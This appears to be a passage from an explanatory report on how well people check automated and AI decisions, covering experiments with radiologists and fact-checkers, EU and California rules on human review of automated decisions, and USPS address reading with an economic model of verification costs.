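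### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether good advice improves decisions on average. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. In some cases the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the chance of each abnormality, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

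The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions raised accuracy when they confidently ruled out an abnormality and lowered it when they were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Access to the clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

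The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

To see how the second mistake can hurt, suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on a scan and estimates a 30% chance that the patient has the abnormality. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 40%. If that estimate contains no other information, the radiologist should stay at 30%.

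A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will raise the estimate instead. The AI's 40% is odds of 2 to 3, six times the odds of 1 to 9 for an average patient. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds of 3 to 7 by six gives 18 to 7, or 72%. The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight, so a typical one would end up a little above 40%. Their choices implied that a false positive was about half as bad as a false negative, which justifies follow-up above 33%. The typical radiologist would therefore order a follow-up because of the AI's prediction, even though the evidence did not justify one.

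Underweighting the AI's predictions reduces the harm from double counting, but it also means that radiologists adjust their assessments too little when the AI is confident and right. Telling them to trust the AI more could therefore help when it is confident but do more harm when it is uncertain.

### Giving each case to a person or the machine

If people combine their own judgment with the machine's this badly, it may be better to let one of them decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's predictions to calculate how best to divide the X-rays between the AI and radiologists, counting the cost of wrong decisions and about $10 for each human reading. If a missed abnormality costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The calculation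 considers one abnormality at a time, but a radiologist can check an X-ray for many.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested such a division in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants could search the web, but the model could not.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
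|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its prediction | 74.9% |

Splitting the statements between the AI and people worked better than having people decide all of them with the AI's advice. Once the AI had decided the cases where it was confident, showing people its predictions on the rest made no significant difference. People still contributed on those cases, since they were right 62% of the time when the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true.

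Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. Spending less time explained little of the lost accuracy. Overconfidence was a bigger problem, as 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The radiologists had instead mainly underrated the AI, so training that helps one group may not help the other.

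People can add less when the model is better. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, scores 86.4% alone when it can search the web. Sending people the 13.9% of statements on which it was least certain would raise accuracy only to 86.7%, while having people decide every statement with its advice would lower it to 83.0%. These are predictions based on how people responded to the older model. The newer model's true accuracy may also be higher, since 12 of 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

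An organisation that divides its cases this way still needs an audit sample, because nobody sees the machine's confident errors.

### The average result across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

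People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI alone was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
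|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds can reject a bad identification and accept a good one, but people who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones have little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

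The better of the two is a demanding benchmark. An organisation may not know in advance which is better, and picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever did better by chance in the experiment. The losses were also specific to decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27). For tasks such as writing, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero.

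Newer studies have found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments involving generative AI. As of October 2026, the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

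The clearest change is that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the fact-checking experiment. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments with a fixed division of subtasks, too few to tell whether this helped. The newer pattern doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The human checks on the AI agents' work were also small.

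### Why people miss rare targets

Most of these experiments include far more errors than a reviewer sees in ordinary work. The results may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that imitated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When half of the mammograms in a session showed cancer, readers missed 12%.

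People who seldom find a target learn to expect none, so they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. This reduces false alarms and can be reasonable when targets are rare and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but not when missing a tumour or weapon is far worse than taking a second look.

The effect makes a reviewer's job harder as software improves. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. A manager who measured d on a test set full of errors would then overestimate it. With wages of $2 and a loss of $100, as in the earlier example, a fall in d from 80% to 60% raises the minimum chance of error that justifies a review from 3.7% to 4.9%.

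People also overlook things they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and about 83% failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. A reviewer who checks only whether the software's chosen category fits may overlook a problem that the categories don't cover.

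### When deferral fills the queue with one category

A model that defers its doubtful cases to people changes the mix of cases they see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Too Much of the Same*, using chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three deferral methods each sent people about 10% of all images, but 38–48% of the images with a collapsed lung.

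On that dataset, deferral would make the queue less lopsided than the incoming images. If 3% of 10,000 incoming images show a collapsed lung, the queue of 1,000 would contain roughly 115 to 145 such images, or about 12–15%. The queue becomes lopsided toward a category that is rare in the training data but common in use. In a test with galaxy photographs, the researchers removed most examples of one type from the training data, and that type made up 67–91% of the deferred images. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a similar problem with COVID cases in 2020.

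In one experiment, 226 online participants sorted 150 galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, and the other two saw 90% of one type. People did worse on whichever type was more common. They correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies in the balanced group, but 62% in the group where 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

This is the opposite of what happens with rare targets, where people miss the uncommon item. The researchers think participants expected a more even mix, as students do in a multiple-choice exam. After answering "smooth" many times in a row, they began to doubt themselves and switched to "non-smooth". In the lopsided groups, these switches were more often wrong after longer runs of the same answer.

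The explanation is tentative because it came from an exploratory analysis. The participants were also untrained, received no feedback and did not know what mix to expect. A bank investigator who knows that most alerts are false is less likely to be surprised by a run of them, and may be more likely to miss the rare true one. Both effects mean that the same reviewer's accuracy on the same cases can change when a manager moves the threshold, although learning-to-defer methods usually assume that it stays constant.

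### Colonoscopies without AI

Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their checks useful. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025) summarises and criticises the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

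The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. None of these examinations used AI, but in the later period the doctors were using it in other colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

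The study was observational, so something else may have changed when doctors started using AI. Zhou points out that the patients before and after differed, that it isn't clear whether all the later ones were randomly assigned to an examination without AI, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate, so it cannot explain the fall.

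The medical importance of the fall is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they show no sign that doctors began to miss the most dangerous growths.

The researchers defended their result in The Hospitalist by noting that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. They also pointed out that centres with higher starting rates had larger falls. This second pattern is weak support, because a centre whose rate was high by chance in the first period would tend to have a lower rate in the second even if AI had no effect.

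Omer Ahmad of University College London, who did not take part in the study, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of such a loss of skill, according to Healthcare in Europe. But three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less watchful because they were used to software pointing things out, which would be easier to reverse. A study that followed the same doctors for longer, alongside others who never used AI, could help distinguish between these explanations.

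### Showing uncertainty

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to warn reviewers when the machine is unsure. The 2024 meta-analysis found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still did worse when the AI was uncertain. In the fact-checking experiment, a three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability (72.5% and 72.3%).

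Telling people when to ignore the AI may work better. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that does this for mammograms. It labels the AI's reading as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and suggests that radiologists use their own judgment on the uncertain ones. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the new system, though the article's summary gives the last figure as 93%.

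That is a large improvement, but it was reported in a conference presentation. The images must also have included many cancers, since about a third of the women unaided readers cleared had the disease. Specificity did not differ significantly, so it isn't clear how many extra false alarms the system would cause in ordinary screening.

A general warning seems to help less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, says clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Such a warning gives them no way to tell which advice to reject. Dratsch has also suggested teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published the mammogram experiment, but that experiment did not test either idea.

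### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers can't simply copy the machine's answer if they must commit to their own first. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) tested people who interpreted X-rays, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their minds. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 for students) when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the feedback would improve accuracy on average as long as the AI was right more than 26% of the time, or 42% for students.

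The results show that making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer doesn't remove automation bias, but they don't show whether people would have done worse if they had seen the answer at the start. In the chest X-ray experiment, one group of 35 radiologists read every case without AI and then again with AI, and the researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality.

When reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer, a manager can check whether their later changes of mind correct more answers than they spoil. But this takes as long as a full unaided review, so it suits serious decisions better than routine ones.

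### Planted cases and rotation

Planted test cases have better experimental support as a way to reduce misses when targets are rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to make people search more carefully. Most failed, but a short period of retraining with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. People continued to search more carefully after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Scattering a few planted errors through a queue and reporting the results a month later may therefore achieve much less.

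A manager can also measure d directly by planting errors. If the manager plants 50 wrong labels and the reviewer corrects 30, d is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. In the earlier example, that range puts the threshold for review between 4.0% and 6.4%. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, because a reviewer who catches obvious mistakes may still miss plausible ones.

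None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers between tasks. Rotation might reduce fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain the galaxy results, since accuracy didn't change over the 150 images. Rotation between work with and without AI might preserve skills, but the Polish doctors were already doing both when their detection rate without AI fell.

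## Laws that require a person to review automated decisions

Several laws now require people to oversee automated decisions, or let someone affected by one ask for a person to review it. These laws set few standards for how well the person must do the job, although experiments show that people often accept a machine's mistakes.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a €10,000 loan to Anna, who lives in Germany. Two European Union laws are relevant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and limits decisions made without a person. The AI Act of 2024 sets out how people must be able to oversee the software, but its oversight duties do not yet apply.

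### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or produces credit scores that can prevent someone from getting a loan.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In Anna's case these are a software company and the bank. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, overseers must be able to:

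- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output, in any particular situation
- stop it safely

A loan officer who could do all this might notice that the software had treated Anna's maternity pay as a permanent fall in income, and reverse the refusal. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't say that an officer has to look at Anna's application. A bank might argue that one employee who monitors refusal rates and can stop the system is enough.

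The article also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch (d in the cost rule). Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for such a minimum, since general warnings seem to do little to reduce the bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets it organise their work as it likes. The bank must also tell Anna that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about her, and keep the system's automatic logs. If the logs record when officers overrule the software, a supervisor could use them to find officers who never overrule it.

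### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium's software wrongly matches 100 visitors with fans on a banned list, and each of two checkers mistakenly confirms 20 of the matches. If the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only about four. But if 10 of the visitors look so much like a banned fan that anyone would confirm the match, and each checker's other 10 mistakes are random, both will confirm about 11. The second checker then removes nearly half of the first checker's errors, instead of 80%. Requiring both checkers to agree also rejects more correct matches. If each independently confirms 90% of the correct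 matches, both will confirm only about 81%.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most serious uses. Police who search recorded footage still may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's match, but the Act doesn't specify how much further evidence they need.

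### When the AI Act's duties begin

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law came into force that postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
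| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay is due to missing technical standards and slow work by national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

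Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will cover it, including copies sold later, only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and have none of these duties if the same model had gone on sale by November 2027 and its design had not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

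The exemption gives providers a reason to release systems early and then avoid changing them. It may not last long for credit scoring, because a model that predicted repayment well in 2027 may need a redesign when interest rates or employment levels change.

The same amendment weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for trained and competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.

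### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A bank may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with Anna, EU or national law authorises it, or she explicitly consents. Even then, she must be able to have a person intervene, give her side and contest the result.

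A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "refuse" whenever a credit agency sends a low score. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar arrangement in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman the court calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

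The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer a loan when the score was low. The judges also worried that consumers would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

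Suppose two banks each receive 100 applications with low scores. At the first, employees refuse 98 without opening the applicants' files. At the second, they read payslips and bank statements, and lend to 40 of the applicants. The score plays a determining role at the first bank but probably not at the second. The court gave no percentage that separates the two, and a high refusal rate alone doesn't prove that the score played a determining role, because a third bank might carefully review every file and still refuse 98 if the score was nearly always right.

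The judgment treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't know about it. The right to human intervention is weaker because people have to invoke it. If a bank wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people a year, 100 of them ask for a review and the reviewer corrects 60 of those decisions, 940 people are still wrongly refused.

People also need to know why they were refused before they can contest the decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that they can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach the result.

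The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed signs that member states had dropped a restructuring of the article. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April negotiating note, keeps the prohibition but clarifies one exception, so that a bank could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made the decision. This would make it easier to refuse Anna automatically, although she could still ask for a person afterwards.

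EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 remains the law.

### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically, but Article 20 bars them from deciding complaints solely by automated means. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise these decisions. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and people whose reports a platform rejected can complain too. Small companies are generally exempt.

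The word "supervision" is open to interpretation, since the article doesn't set a minimum review time or require the employee to read the post. If a language model drafts every decision and an employee approves 120 an hour, each complaint gets 30 seconds. That may be enough to catch an obvious mistake, such as a breastfeeding photo that software removed as pornography, but it is unlikely to be enough to judge a sarcastic post about a local politician.

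### California's test for human involvement

California's privacy regulations include a test for whether a person is genuinely involved in an automated decision. The state approved its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, a person's judgment in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending.

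A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the software's output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An employee who sees only a score and clicks "refuse" does not count. If nobody qualifies, the business must tell people about the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out. It does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

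California's test describes the reviewer's work more clearly than the word "solely" in Article 22, but it may cover fewer decisions than the SCHUFA judgment. If an officer reviews the whole file, the decision falls outside California's rules even if the officer then relies heavily on the score. An earlier draft would have covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that wording.

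The test also covers what reviewers know and do, not whether they catch errors, so the inexperienced radiologists who corrected only about 20% of wrong ratings could have passed it.

If Anna lived in California, she might gain little from these rules, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a bank collects for a loan. Federal law would entitle her to the main reasons for a refusal, but not to a human reviewer. US banking regulators have separate rules on when people must investigate a money-laundering alert.

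### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found two main problems. First, people can't reliably do what the policies require. They often fail to spot a system's mistakes, and when they overrule it, they may replace good advice with worse judgments. Second, the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial systems seem acceptable. When something goes wrong, an agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it, although managers chose the software and its supplier built it.

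Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that wrongly refuses or approves 10% of claims, but the law doesn't allow software to decide claims alone. The agency adds a reviewer who corrects 20% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. The error rate falls from 10% to 8.9%. The agency can now use the software legally, but nearly all the harm that justified the prohibition remains.

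Green's objection is most convincing when the reviewer has only the information the software had. A reviewer who can talk to Anna can learn that her maternity pay ends in March. In Michigan's review of fraud findings that staff had handled, new information from claimants led to about 15% of the reversals. A right to be heard may therefore correct errors that a reviewer would miss by rereading the same file.

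People may also value a hearing even if it doesn't change the result. That is a good reason to offer one, but it doesn't show that the hearing makes the system accurate enough to use.

### Authority, training and time

One reply to Green is that legislators should improve the reviewer's job rather than abolish it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that governance specialists think oversight depends on AI literacy, training and authority. They don't consider it a complete answer to AI risks.

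Authority to reverse an automated decision is the easiest of these to write into a law, and both the AI Act and California's rules require it. Reviewers who have this authority may still seldom use it if every reversal needs a manager's approval, as a consultant once proposed in Michigan. The same may happen if a bank disciplines loan officers whose borrowers default but not those who reject applicants who would have repaid. Legislators could require organisations to remove such penalties, although a regulator would have trouble detecting informal ones.

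Training can help if it shows reviewers which errors a particular system makes. Anna's bank could give officers past cases in which the software misread parental leave or seasonal work. This would do little to help them catch errors that nobody has identified yet.

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, and longer reviews need more staff. If a bank refuses 960 applications a day and an officer spends five minutes reviewing each, the bank needs 10 officers working eight-hour days. At 20 minutes each, it needs 40. A fixed minimum would waste time on simple cases, but an organisation could at least publish how long its reviews take, since a median of 12 seconds, for example, would be hard to defend.

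### Proof before deployment

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The benefits agency could test its reviewers on 2,000 old claims whose correct answers it had established. The software would get about 200 wrong. The reviewers would correct 40 of these and wrongly change 18 of the other 1,800, leaving 22 fewer errors. A test of that size would have roughly an 80% chance of showing that the improvement wasn't due to luck. It would also show how small the improvement was, which might persuade the agency to fix the software first.

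Loan decisions are harder to test because a bank can see whether the people it lent to repaid, but never learns whether the people it refused would have. It could test whether officers notice planted mistakes, such as a wrong income or another person's debt. To learn more, it would have to lend to some applicants the software had rejected and accept some losses.

Tests of reviewers done before deployment go out of date. Reviewers may behave differently after a year of routine cases, so an agency would need to repeat the tests. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system's design to allow effective oversight, but it doesn't require a bank using the system to measure how many errors its officers catch.

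### What enforcement shows so far

The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply yet, so there is no evidence on their enforcement. In an opinion article published by the IAPP, one practitioner writes, from personal impression rather than a survey, that companies preparing for these duties point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

Courts have enforced Article 22 against token reviews. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had been involved in the decisions, but the court found that it hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. The drivers won a right to information about the decisions.

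Regulators have often fined companies for failing to explain automated decisions. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 because it refused to give a customer specific reasons after its software rejected his or her credit card application, despite a high income and a good credit record. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that the complaint systems of Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain their appeals or supply evidence. A person reviewing appeals in such a system would have little more information than the software had.

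There is less evidence on outcomes. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The group suggested that clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors' reaction. Clerks corrected less than a tenth of the software's errors if it was wrong about 10% of people, but could have corrected nearly all of them if it was wrong about only 1%.

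A regulator could check how well clerks review the software's decisions by having a second clerk categorise a random sample of people without seeing the software's answer, and then investigating the disagreements.

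## Postal address readers and economic models of checking work

The US Postal Service (USPS) has used people to read addresses only where its machines couldn't, so its staffing shows how the need for people changed as the machines improved. About 32,000 people once did this work, but by April 2024 just over 730 did. Staffing in other tasks may not reflect need in this way, because a law can keep people in a task whatever it costs.

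When a sorting machine can't read an address, it sends an image to a remote encoding centre, where an employee called a keyer types in what is missing. The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine, reports that keyers must process an image every 4.1 seconds and take speed and accuracy tests twice a week.

The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and within three years USPS had 55. When the second-to-last one closed in 2013, its manager said that USPS had always known technology would make the centres unnecessary, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). Only the Salt Lake City centre remains. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* says that machines could read fewer than half of addresses in the 1990s and can now read about 99%.

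| Year | Centres | Staff | Images sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | about 32,000 at the peak | 19 billion |
| 2015 | 1 | over 1,600 | 2 billion |
| 2022 | 1 | about 870 | 1.1 billion |
| 2024 | 1 | over 730 | 0.84 billion |

The last two totals assume that the reported daily averages, 3 million and 2.3 million images, held all year. An operations manager later told CBS News that the centre had handled about a billion items in the past year, according to Postal Times' *Inside secretive USPS facility where workers sit in silence*. USPS still listed the centre as a separate unit in 2026.

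Since 2015, the numbers of staff and images have fallen together, with each employee handling about 1.2 million images a year. At the peak, the figure was about half that. Keyers at that time had to move to terminals assigned to a particular city, but any keyer can now process images from anywhere in the country, so fewer need to wait for work. The early centres may also have had more part-time staff.

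### Better machines and fewer handwritten letters

The number of images people must read equals the volume of mail multiplied by the share that machines can't read. USPS attributes the decline in this number to both better software and a large drop in handwritten letters. The two causes are hard to separate because a drop in handwritten letters reduces the volume of mail and also makes the average address easier to read.

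Suppose a town sends 500 handwritten and 500 printed letters a day, and its machines can't read 80% of the handwritten ones or 20% of the printed ones. Better machines would reduce these shares to 10% and 1%.

| Change | Letters sent | Letters for people | Read by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 400 fewer handwritten letters | 600 | 180 | 70% |
| Better machines | 1,000 | 55 | 94.5% |
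| Both | 600 | 15 | 97.5% |

In the second row, the read rate rises by 20 percentage points even though the machines are the same. Easier mail may also explain some of the real rise to 99%.

The published figures are also not quite consistent. If the share of mail that machines couldn't read fell from over 50% to 1% and the volume of mail stayed the same, the 19 billion images of 1997 should have fallen to less than 380 million. The centre received more than twice that number in 2024. The 1% figure probably leaves out some of the centre's work, which includes packages, change-of-address forms and customs declarations. In 2015 machines could read 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages, so a package was about 20 times as likely as a letter to need a person.

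When machines read about 99% of addresses, small improvements greatly reduce the number of jobs left for people. Read rates of 98.6% and 99.4% both round to 99%, but the second leaves people with less than half as much work. That difference alone could account for nearly all of the fall in images between 2015 and 2024.

Some of the remaining items are hard for reasons other than handwriting. People write the lines of an address in the wrong order, or a printer breaks a street number across two lines. One envelope was addressed to "The yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore". It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping someone there would know the house. A child's letter to "Grandma" may have too little information for anyone to work out the address.

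An organisation can also change what people send to reduce the share that machines fail to read. Representatives of Canada Post visited the centre in Salt Lake City and, instead of setting up a similar one, decided to make customers print their addresses. The centre's manager doubts that USPS will do the same.

### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human checking will become the main limit on what the economy can produce as machines improve, although the postal example might suggest that it will disappear. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

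Their model gives each task two costs. The first is the cost to automate it:

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

H is the amount of information the task requires, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data, such as a company's records of past cases. Doubling computing power halves the cost, and doubling both computing power and knowledge cuts it to a quarter.

The second is the cost to verify the result:

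cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the delay before the truth is known and S is the expert's experience. Experience reduces the cost because an experienced expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. But if an expert with twice the experience charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more.

Automating a task pays when it costs less than a worker would. A check is affordable when it costs less than the verification budget B, the most anyone will pay to check the task. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions they meet.

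| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone, where a company may save money by using software without checking its work, while customers or the public bear much of the harm. They call this harm a "Trojan Horse" externality and calculate it by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share that nobody reliably checks and by the degree to which the AI departs from what people intended. If 30% of the work is unchecked and a tenth of that goes wrong, 3% of the total is harmful.

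### A letter and a five-year loan

Suppose a keyer costs $25 an hour, or about 2.8 cents for each 4.1-second image, and a machine reads a legible address for 0.1 cents. A person can check the machine's reading at a glance, so t is about four seconds. With S at 1, the check also costs about 2.8 cents. If USPS would pay up to 10 cents, the letter is in the safe industrial zone. USPS still has no reason to check every letter, because the rule for a single item also depends on how likely an error is.

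A scrawled address that machines can't yet read is in the human artisan zone. As computing power and data grow, the cost of automating the reading falls below 2.8 cents and the address moves into the safe industrial zone. In the model's terms, most of the keyers' work disappeared this way.

With a small business loan, by contrast, the bank may not know for five years, or about 10,000 working hours, whether the borrower will repay. Suppose software can approve the loan for $1 and a credit officer earns $50 an hour. If S is 1,000, the officer can judge whether the borrower will repay in 10 hours, so the check costs $500. If the bank will spend at most $200, the loan is in the runaway risk zone. It would move to the safe zone if an officer could make the same judgment in under four hours, or if the loan were large enough to justify spending more than $500.

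The result depends heavily on which delay the formula uses. If USPS learned of a misread address only when a carrier failed to deliver the letter two days later, the check would cost 48 hours of wages, or $1,200. Catalini and colleagues count waiting time because somebody remains responsible for the outcome until it is known. But a bank can make thousands of loans and set money aside for the expected losses, without paying an officer to wait five years for each loan. The formula therefore probably overstates the cost of slow feedback when losses are small and unrelated, though less so when one mistake could ruin the bank.

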